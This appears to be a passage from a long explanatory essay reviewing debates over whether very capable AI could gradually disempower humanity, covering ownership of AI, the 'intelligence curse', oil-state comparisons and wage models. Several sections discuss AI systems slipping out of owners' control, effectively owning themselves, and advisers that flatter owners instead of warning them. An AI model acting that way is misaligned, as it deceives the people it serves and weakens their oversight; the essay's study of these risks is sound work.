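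Pensioners pose the opposite difficulty. Rich countries spend heavily on them, even though they have stopped working and will not start again. But pensioners can vote, and many have working children who would otherwise have to support them, so their case cannot show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. It does suggest that votes and family feeling can provide some of the protection that the paper attributes to economic dependence.

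It seems safer to assume only that the power to withhold work is one of several things protecting people, and that very capable AI would remove that power. The argument can still be made on this assumption, but it is less alarming because the result depends on how well votes, laws and sympathy protect people without it.

### Would people not notice and stop it?

People might notice their displacement late because the early signs could be good. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would get pay rises in the early years of such a transition, so they would have little reason to oppose it.

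Noticing the displacement would not be enough to stop it. A rule that limits AI gives up some of the value AI could have produced, and the more it gives up, the harder companies will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. The authors therefore see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, though they still recommend them, along with better measurement of people's influence and new ways to strengthen it. They think people can currently intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

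In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds it more plausible that power will end up with a few people or with misaligned AI than that people will be disempowered gradually. He thinks the slow pace of gradual disempowerment should help, because people will understand the problem much better once it is under way and will have powerful AI to help them respond. In the extreme version, where every human being is losing, they all have a strong reason to fix it.

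Some of the people who wrote the paper have answered objections like this in online discussions. One said the outcome depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. If it is easy, they may be fine, but if it is hard, they may fall into the trap even though they see it coming. Another doubted that people could remain the decision-makers and merely take advice from AI. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to reach a considered decision will not survive. That is believable for a firm that trades shares, but less so for a parliament deciding whether AI companies may own newspapers, since most countries would survive a month-long debate.

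### Who would have the power instead?

If people lose power, someone or something else presumably gains it, but Kulveit and colleagues say little about who or what. They write that AI systems may come to command a growing share of resources, and mention in passing that some may effectively own themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control, and doubted that AI systems would collude against them, since systems in America and China seem unlikely to work together.

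The argument does not require collusion, as thezvi replied. Nobody was ever in charge of the whole economy, but people's wishes still shaped it because people made the decisions and did the work. He thought Cowen had also assumed that every AI system would have an owner who controlled it. He proposed a seventh premise, that AI systems will increasingly act without an owner's direct control because owners who let them run will outcompete owners who supervise them. This helps, but an owner who never checks on her AI system can still collect the profits. The premise therefore explains how she might lose track of what the system does better than how she would lose the money.

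Kulveit thinks most powerful AI systems will work for institutions, such as ministries and companies, and that the people nominally in charge often serve the institution more than they direct it. He pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has little say in how it does so or where the money goes. The argument can therefore hold even if all AI is aligned, because each system follows its instructions while the institutions giving them gradually stop needing to please anyone.

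However, people may be able to hand decisions to AI without losing what those decisions were for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. As with the owner and her AI agent, this depends on whether people could change course if they wanted to.

### A slide without opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy makes a different kind of objection to the paper and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that in both scenarios all the feedback makes matters worse, none of it slows AI down, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He attributes this to technological determinism, the habit of treating technology as developing by its own logic while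 society merely reacts.

Jedlička proposes several ways events could go differently. People act on what they believe is happening, which is why a sound bank can fail if its depositors expect it to. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them redundant, they might force a change in the law years before AI could do so. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity" and observes that predictions of AI dominance could provoke one and so turn out false. Threatened workers also organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He can imagine politics dividing between people who depend on AI companies for their living and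 people AI has displaced.

People's psychological reactions to AI could speed up their displacement or slow it. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI is taking away a freedom and will fight to get it back.

The criticism is mostly fair, though a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several forms of resistance, including regulation, taxes and cultural norms that would limit AI. They also consider revolt, but say that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. However, they treat resistance as something to recommend or rule out, without working out who would resist, when, or how successfully.

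Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The screenwriters were in a stronger position because the studios still needed them to write scripts. If the premise about dependence is even partly right, this sort of resistance is strongest while AI cannot yet do the work and weakens as AI improves. The outcome would then depend heavily on timing, which neither side has modelled. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government that crushed the unrest might make the existing order more secure.

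He also doubts that one outcome would cover the whole world. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition between countries will wear down these differences. Researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable. At a July 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped convene, Morgan MacInnes argued from history that technological competition can push states to reduce the protections they give their citizens. Liam Patell responded with an evolutionary game theory model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing.

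The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path into stages: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful influence, and then they lose any realistic means of getting it back. Evidence for one stage does not establish the next. A country could delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the ability to replace its AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The 2025 paper gives reasons these might fail, including the decline in training and the power of AI-equipped police. A country that still had textbooks and a few old practitioners could presumably train people again with some effort, but a police force that no longer needed people would be much harder to undo.

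Duvenaud remained pessimistic after the workshop. He said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that "no one has yet proposed, in my mind, any especially plausible trajectory" in which AI reaches human level and human interests remain respected. Speakers had offered several starting points. Richard Ngo suggested the relationship between parents and children as a model for living with more powerful beings, and Beatrice Erkers described a future in which countries coordinate to keep AI a tool. Duvenaud's remark carries some weight because he had looked for such a proposal and invited people who might have one. But ten of the thirteen recorded talks lasted eight minutes or less, and he said that thinking in the area was undeveloped. He and his colleagues planned a second workshop for that December, with a longer list of speakers.

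## The view that people lose their work but keep control as owners

The most familiar answer to Duvenaud's challenge is that people could keep control through ownership. A landlord can collect rent without repairing the building, and a shareholder can live for decades on a company's profits without working there. Tom Davidson thinks some people could keep control of very capable AI in much the same way, as does Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Nearly everyone might lose their work, but the owners of the AI systems would own what those systems produced and could still tell them what to do.

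Both were responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and both assume that AI does what its owner intends. Davidson accepts that all people could lose power even then, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this guess in rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, so his reasoning matters more than the number.

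### Income without wages

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that somebody has to receive an economy's income. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all of it goes to the people who own capital, such as land, data centres and companies. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which people's own spending fell to 14 per cent of the economy. If companies spend the other 86 per cent on new data centres and power stations, their shareholders own those too, and could in principle vote to build fewer of them and pay a dividend.

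AI systems might earn wages if the law let them hold money. Davidson expects those wages to be low, much as Thomas Malthus thought human wages stayed low because the population grows until pay barely covers survival. If an AI accountant earned more than its chips and electricity cost, somebody would have a reason to run another copy, and competition between copies would push wages down until they only covered those costs. AI systems would then have no money left over to buy up the economy. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

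Davidson also doubts that competition between firms would transfer ownership, since an owner can let her AI system work without interference and without giving it ownership of the company. Greenblatt adds that an owner's AI can use any strategy that an AI without an owner could use, then hand her the proceeds. This claim, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, holds only if keeping the AI answerable to her puts it at little disadvantage.

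Greenblatt also thinks the owners could cheaply keep everyone else alive, since food for all of humanity costs about 1 per cent of world output. A critic replied that food is a minimal standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take nearly all of today's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would also cost about 1 per cent of output.

### Whether owners would see it coming

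Greenblatt expects shareholders and directors to ask an AI adviser about the consequences of any change in how their company is run. If the adviser predicts that the change will leave them powerless, they can vote against it. This works even if they aren't public-spirited and don't cooperate with one another. Davidson makes a similar argument about the leaders of governments and AI companies. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading laboratories would all lose power while truthful advisers were warning them. They are few enough to strike a bargain, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them coordinate.

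One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that powerful people might knowingly accept a bad bargain. They would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, and after that their AI could do anything with what they had owned. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted.

Davidson found a different weakness when he argued against his own view. Companies might know how to build truthful advisers but not sell them, because many customers like flattery and an AI that criticised its maker's conduct would embarrass the maker. After some years, even the companies' own executives might have no truthful model to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to everything else. However, it might not carry over to the advice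 that owners most need. An owner would soon find out if her adviser had misread the tax code, but she could take decades to find out that it was wrong about whether she was losing control of her company.

Kulveit's comparison with the British King, who has kept his titles but very little of his power, suggests that an owner could end up with nothing but the title. One reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that English kings lost their power through force or the threat of it. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up most of what was left with those examples in mind. If AI owners are like these kings, they will keep their power until somebody threatens them with force. Another reader added that medieval kings depended on their nobles, and so had never held as much power as they claimed. An owner also depends on other people, because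 ownership is worth little unless courts and police enforce it.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares much more about whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, than about who makes them.

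This is persuasive where people know what they want and an expert knows better how to get it. A cancer patient wants the treatment to work, and she loses little by letting a better judge choose the drug. Delegating is also her own decision, and a rule against it would reduce her control over her life.

But an owner can get what she wants without having effective authority, which requires that she can find out what her AI is doing and change its instructions. A handover to aligned AI can leave her able to do both, since truthful AI advisers would make it easier to find out what was happening and she could take back any decision she had delegated. If the handover is permanent, she would have no authority even if she got everything she wanted for the rest of her life.

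Parents make decisions for a ten-year-old for a few years, until the child grows up and takes over, but people whom AI permanently outclasses would never reach that stage. Someone who cares only about results also has reason to worry about this, because she may be wrong about whether the AI is aligned. If it turns out to be serving someone else, she will need the power to take her decisions back.

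An owner would also want to know that her wishes were her own. Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they choose what to watch, read and buy. If AI exploits some people's weaknesses, Davidson expects them to do visibly badly and others to copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, while culture largely creates them. He thinks Elon Musk, for example, absorbs ideas from anonymous social media accounts whose owners have less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that made the culture. But that ownership would protect the owners better than it protected the audiences.

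In government, the outcome depends largely on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit argues that if the American government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic will become a dictatorship, though he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson would rather give everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. One of Kulveit's co-authors was unsure that this would be enough, even if every representative were completely loyal. For example, towns in an arms race might each have a highly skilled AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats would also be skilled at making threats.

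### A household with $20,000 in shares

A household that earns $60,000 a year in wages and owns $20,000 in shares would receive $1,000 a year from those shares at a 5 per cent yield. To replace the wage, it would need $1.2 million in shares, sixty times what it has. Growing its shares to that amount at 5 per cent a year, with every dividend reinvested, would take about 84 years, and the household would need something else to live on in the meantime.

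An AI boom would help. Capital now receives about 40 per cent of American income. If all income went to capital and the economy grew tenfold, total income from capital would be 25 times as large. The household's $1,000 would become $25,000 if it had kept its share of that total. Its income from capital would match the lost wage only if the economy grew to 24 times its present size.

If the neighbours earn the same wage but own $2 million in shares, their income today is $160,000, about 2.6 times the first household's $61,000. Once wages disappear, their income will be a hundred times the first household's, however fast the economy grows, because they own a hundred times as much in shares. Wages keep the gap fairly small today because even a family with few assets can sell its labour.

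### Holding a share of the whole economy

The calculation assumed the household kept its share of all the capital in the economy. Kulveit doubts that ordinary savers can do this during rapid technological change. An index fund, the usual way to buy a little of everything, holds companies already listed on the stock market. Suppose those companies own four fifths of the economy's capital today, and new private companies then grow until the listed ones own only one fifth. A saver who held the fund throughout would then have a quarter of her original share of the economy's capital, even if the fund rose every year.

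In 2025, someone answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. At most, they could get an indirect stake through an index fund holding listed companies that had invested in AI laboratories. Davidson had expected people to get AI systems to invest for them, as rich people use venture capitalists now, but even a good adviser cannot buy shares that its client is legally barred from owning. Another participant noted that these rules would keep out AI systems at least as effectively as people. The likely beneficiaries are therefore the people who can legally invest, so the objection is a good reason to expect power to become concentrated, but not to expect everybody to lose it.

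Kulveit's other reply is that people who lived on dividends or benefits would depend on the state for everything. Property exists because governments enforce it, and a tax on AI reaches the public only if a government collects the money and pays it out. Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state. The answer was that a person who loses her savings today can still go to work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In a society without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This explains why confiscation would do more harm, but not why it would be more likely. However, a government might be more willing to confiscate property if it no longer needed its people.

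### Which people would be the owners

Davidson accepts that most people could lose out. He expects economic power to become highly concentrated and says that only a small fraction of people own significant capital. Greenblatt likewise doesn't think a typical person should find his argument reassuring. Both mainly argue that some people would keep power, which could be true even if nearly everyone else lost it.

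Share ownership in the United States is already far from equal. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the poorer half of American households held 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026. If everybody's income came from shares alone, that half would receive about 1 per cent of it. The next 40 per cent of households held 11.6 per cent, down from 17.2 per cent in 1989, which leaves about 87 per cent for the richest tenth.

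Share ownership is also very uneven within the richest tenth. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* reports holdings of $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, about half of the national total. The Federal Reserve also estimates that roughly $13.3 trillion of this belonged to the richest 0.1 per cent, and that the rest of the top tenth held $20.9 trillion. The richest 0.1 per cent owned over twenty times as much in shares as the poorer half of the country.

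Other wealth is somewhat more widely spread, because many families own homes. But CBS News reported that the top 1 per cent owned 31.7 per cent of all American wealth in the third quarter of 2025. That was the highest share since records began in 1989, and roughly equal to the share of the bottom 90 per cent combined. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that a record 33 per cent of household wealth was in the stock market at the end of 2025. Rich households own most of those shares, so this record is weak evidence of how a typical family would live without wages.

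Owning shares also often brings little influence over the company. A saver with an index fund usually leaves the voting to the fund's manager. One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* admitted he had very little sense of what the companies he owned shares in were doing. The household with $20,000 in shares benefits from its companies' earnings but has almost no say in how they are run.

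Most people are not American, and many countries have no large AI company to tax. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that governments would extend payments such as a basic income to foreigners. They also expect less immigration, because rich countries admit foreigners mainly for their work. A person's country of birth could then matter even more than it does now. Within each country, whoever had capital when AI replaced labour would keep the advantage, since nobody could catch up by working, and a family's position might depend on whether a relative had once worked at a company like OpenAI.

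A few people could end up with this much power without anyone trying to seize it. Davidson finds it plausible that the owners of capital could let markets and politics run as usual while most other people lost their influence. He is more worried about coups, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state, because he thinks those would concentrate power further.

### The intelligence curse

Most of the people who would lose out still have a vote and could use it to tax the owners. The poorer half of American households own hardly any shares, but they make up a large part of the electorate. The tax needed might be quite small. If labour receives 60 of the 100 units that an economy produces, and AI makes the economy ten times as large, the government could replace every wage at its present level with 6 per cent of output. This would be harder if people lost their wages before the economy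 had grown, because replacing them all would then take 60 per cent of output.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would go on paying. They think powerful organisations, including states and large companies, look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, because educated people earn more. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce. If AI does the work, the financial reason disappears, and they expect powerful organisations to stop investing in people. They call this the intelligence curse.

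The curse could destroy even jobs that AI cannot do. Parents might always want a human teacher for their children, but teachers would still lose their jobs if the government saw no return from funding schools and parents had no wages to pay school fees.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. It would at least suggest that the incentive had changed, though Norway's example suggests that people can still do well after that.

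### What happened in oil states

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Oil states offer a partial test of the argument because they need productive taxpayers less.

The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of Drago and Laine's examples. It has over $24 trillion worth of unmined minerals, and nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals bring a government no income until they are mined, and the World Bank links the country's poverty to war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. It is hard to tell how much of this the minerals caused.

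In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared countries around the world and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. However, the same countries might have been undemocratic without oil. To address this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. This seriously weakens a simple version of the resource curse, in which resource money is enough to make a government stop answering to its people.

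Drago and Laine cite a result that may help explain the disagreement. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway is the best-known case. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. Its state investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

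A family of four's portion of that fund is about $1.2 million, the amount that the household with $60,000 in wages would need. The Norwegian family cannot sell its portion or spend the income as it likes, because the state owns the fund and politicians decide how to use it. The family benefits as an owner might, but its control over the fund comes from voting.

Davidson suggests giving people more direct ownership. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that no government had to renew each year. They would still need the government to enforce their property rights and not to change the law to take the capital back.

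Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same ruler since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and a small group around the president kept the money.

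Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. All else being equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for themselves and their allies, but a credible threat of revolt can push a ruler to build a welfare state. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. On this account, his people benefited from the oil because they could threaten his rule, even though the state did not need their work and gave them little say in government. This counts against the idea that a government that doesn't need its people's labour will always neglect them. It also suggests that very capable AI would be more dangerous if it protected rulers from revolt.

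### Soldiers and voters

States have also needed people to fight. A government that depends on millions of soldiers has a reason to keep them loyal, and some major extensions of the vote came during wars. In 1918, the last year of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while conscripts too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

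These examples don't show that the armies caused the reforms, since campaigners in both countries had been demanding them for years. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, and the Soviet Union raised an enormous army without allowing its soldiers a free election. At most, a government's need for soldiers seems to strengthen people who are already asking for the vote in a country where the government has to listen to them. If AI replaced soldiers, people would lose that advantage, but they wouldn't necessarily lose votes they already had.

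Soldiers' ability to refuse orders may matter more. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs many people to obey. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler with an army of AI systems would need far fewer. They are unsure whether coups would become easier overall, because a government could also program the systems to accept orders only from authorized people. A well-designed system might stop a rebellious general and still give an elected president more control over the army than any president has had.

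Drago and Laine also draw on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from voters' peaceful choices. Most of these causes would probably do less for people whose work and military service nobody needed. Total war made governments depend on the whole population. After the Black Death, surviving workers in parts of Europe could demand higher pay because so many others had died, but a shortage of people would not raise wages if AI could fill the jobs.

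### Where AI is unlike oil

Relying on AI could in some ways leave people weaker than relying on oil does. An oil state still needs some people to run it, whereas Drago and Laine argue that AI and robots would replace people throughout the economy, the army and the civil service. Oil can also run out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries, and has attempted to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A government that got its income from AI would have less reason to do either. Drago and Laine also expect such a government to be much better at detecting plots, and think cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless, leaving people unable to frighten their ruler as the Omanis had frightened theirs.

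In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Oil makes a government richer but doesn't make doctors' time less scarce, whereas AI could make medical advice and teaching very cheap. A government that cared only slightly about its people could then afford to do a lot for them. Drago and Laine themselves give three reasons why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral and political ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and governments gained from having free and educated citizens. They think AI would remove only the last of these. It would make societies richer, and they expect its effect on moral and political ideas to be complicated.

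In many oil states, the government owns the oil company or collects most of the profit. The leading American AI companies are private, so their profits go to shareholders first, and the government has to tax them. Private ownership could protect people from their government, because a ruler without direct control of the money would have to bargain for it. It could also leave the government too dependent on the companies to tax them heavily, as happened with the insurers that replaced their claims handlers. An oil company's power seldom extends much beyond energy, but AI companies could sell to every industry and to the government departments that are supposed to regulate them.

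The United States and many other countries where people use AI already have elections, independent courts and widespread private property, which most oil states lacked when oil money arrived. If Norway is a better guide than Equatorial Guinea, having them is a considerable advantage. The advantage is greatest early on, while employers and governments still need people's work. Voters who wanted something like Davidson's endowment would find it easier to get then, because they could still strike.

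## Whether human work keeps its value

Strikes work only while employers need people's labour, and wages largely depend on that need too. Economists who have modelled very capable AI disagree about whether human work would keep its value. Wages rise for ever in some models and collapse in others, mostly because economists assume different things about what only people will be able to do.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

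A surveyor who values houses might spend eight hours on each valuation, two inspecting the house and six writing the report. If software writes the report, she can value four houses a day instead of one. Competition with other surveyors will push the price down, but if the price only halves, she earns twice as much as before. Her clients have no use for the report without the inspection, so automating the report makes her inspections more valuable.

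If AI lets each surveyor do four times as many valuations, some surveyors will lose their jobs unless lower prices lead people to order four times as many. If orders don't rise at all, three in four surveyors will have to find other work. In earlier waves of new technology, most people who had to find other work did, and real wages rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, attribute this to the generality of human capability. A surveyor can retrain as a teacher, for example, while the machine that replaced a weaver could only weave. That advantage shrinks if AI is general too, because it may already be able to do the job the surveyor retrains for.

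In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the same process for the economy as a whole. They write that hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. Rich people who keep buying equipment therefore push down the return on equipment and push up wages.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A growing stock of machines raises labour's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not been an easy substitute for American workers.

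Some evidence points the other way. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reports that by 2022 labour's share of American income was at its lowest level since the Great Depression. The economist Brent Neiman and his co-authors found that labour's share had fallen in most of the countries they examined, generally furthest where computing and communications equipment had become much cheaper. They concluded that firms were replacing workers with machines. If so, computers may already be easier to substitute for people than most equipment has been. Either way, nearly all of these estimates concern machines that could do only part of a person's job.

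### A model with two inputs

A small model makes the stakes easier to see. Let output Y depend on the amount of AI, A, and the amount of human labour, L:

Y = (A^r + L^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Labour stays fixed at 1 while AI grows from 1 to 100. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, which here is (Y/L)^(1 − r). The labour share is that wage times L, divided by Y.

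With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = AL/(A + L). Output rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the wage rises from 0.25 to 0.98, and the labour share rises from 50 to 99 per cent. One unit of labour cannot produce more than one unit of output, however much AI there is, so extra AI eventually adds almost nothing to output and people collect nearly all the income. The surveyor is in this situation because AI cannot do the inspections.

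If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is 2, output is Y = (√A + √L)², where A is the amount of AI and L is the amount of labour. When A rises from 1 to 100 and L stays at 1, output rises from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11, while labour's share of income falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. Workers earn five and a half times as much as before, but the owners of AI earn 55 times as much.

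If AI and people are perfect substitutes, r is 1 and Y = A + L. Output rises from 2 to 101, the wage stays at 1, and the labour share falls from 50 to about 1 per cent. (The units differ from one elasticity to the next, so the levels are not comparable across the three cases. The changes within each case are.)

The model can also answer a question about power. Setting L to zero gives the output that would remain if everybody stopped working.

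| Elasticity | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.98 | 50% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| 2 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% | 75% → 17% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% | 50% → 1% |

With an elasticity of 2, a general strike would at first cut the economy's output by three quarters. By the end it would cut output by about a sixth, even though wages had risen more than fivefold. Workers could therefore earn high wages without keeping a central role, because they would have much less reason to expect anyone to give way when they threatened to strike.

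A high labour share does not guarantee people a central role either. If the law required a person to sign off on everything an AI system did, the whole economy would depend on those signatures, and the people who signed could charge a great deal for them. They might still be unable to judge anything they signed, like the directors who approved every proposal their company's AI made.

### Comparative advantage and a ceiling on wages

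Economists have an old argument that people will always have something useful to do. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, and the same reasoning applies to people and AI.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or 10 care plans for elderly patients in an hour, and a person can draft one of either. The AI is faster at both. But it could draft ten contracts in the time it spends on a care plan, whereas she could draft only one in the time she spends on a care plan. As long as there is more work than the available AI can do, it makes sense to use the AI for contracts and have her write care plans.

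The argument shows that she has a job, but not that the job pays well. Nobody will pay her more for a care plan than the AI version costs. If AI time costs $50 an hour, a care plan written by AI costs $5. She writes one plan an hour, so her hourly wage cannot exceed $5. If the price of AI time falls to $1 an hour, her maximum wage falls to ten cents.

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, worked out a general version of this ceiling in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, though some kinds might need an enormous amount of it. He assumes that the amount needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a finite level and that the world's computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, a person's wage cannot stay above the value of the computing power that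 would do the same work.

A wage of ten cents an hour would be less terrible than it sounds if prices fell too. With AI time at $1 an hour, a contract costs one cent and a care plan costs ten cents, so an hour's wage buys ten contracts or one care plan, the same as when AI time cost $50. Before AI existed, an hour of the worker's labour produced only one contract, so she can now get more contracts for an hour's work and no fewer care plans. Similarly, Restrepo proves that total wages across the economy after AGI are at least as high as they were before any AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than the AI economy was paying them.

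They could do that only if they could take land and energy with them, because they would still need to produce food. Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails if other scarce resources limit output, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and income from such resources would still rise, which is reassuring mainly for people who own some land. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) found that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals could hold back growth and make wages fall further.

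Restrepo's result also sounds more cheerful than it is, because he compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would necessarily gain from moving from today's economy to full automation. The surveyor's wage, for example, is already higher because software can write a report but cannot inspect a house. If a machine learns to inspect houses, she could lose that gain and still earn more than a surveyor did before computers.

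In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income does much worse than wages because the amount of human labour is fixed while computing power keeps growing. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and eight million. That would take thirty or forty years at roughly the pace since 2007, but could take much less if AI needs less computing power than a brain for the same work. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 calculations a second. At that level, the labour share would be too small to measure.

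### Tasks that hold up the rest

The surveyor did well because inspections were a bottleneck, and clients could not use more reports without more of them. Software development may now have a similar bottleneck. Two 2026 studies, by He and colleagues in July and by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in September, found that AI had increased the output of code far more than the number of finished products. This fits Narayanan's account of engineers who still have to decide what to build and make sure that it works. It would also fit the simpler explanation that much of the extra code was for things nobody wanted.

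Very capable AI raises the question of whether bottlenecks like these would last. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only with more of that work or with its price rising without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science, moving goods and making decisions. He calls work supplementary if the economy could grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it and the price people would pay for more stayed limited. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

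He concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If only people handled logistics, for example, AI could make ever more goods, but the capacity to deliver them would not grow. Eventually a new data centre would add more by running deliveries than by making goods that sat in a warehouse. People alone may still do some supplementary work, but it pays less than the computing cost of replacing them, since higher pay would give somebody a reason to automate it.

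People would keep some jobs, but Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world. The jobs that only people do would be the ones the economy could most easily manage without, and they would not include decision-making.

Two papers reach a different conclusion because they assume that output still depends on some work only people can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model by letting the cost of automation differ between physical and mental tasks. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, observed that skills people find effortless, such as seeing, can be very hard for machines. If automating physical work stays expensive enough, people keep doing it and labour keeps a share of income even when computing power grows without limit. Plumbers might earn very good wages in such an economy while AI systems ran the companies that hired them.

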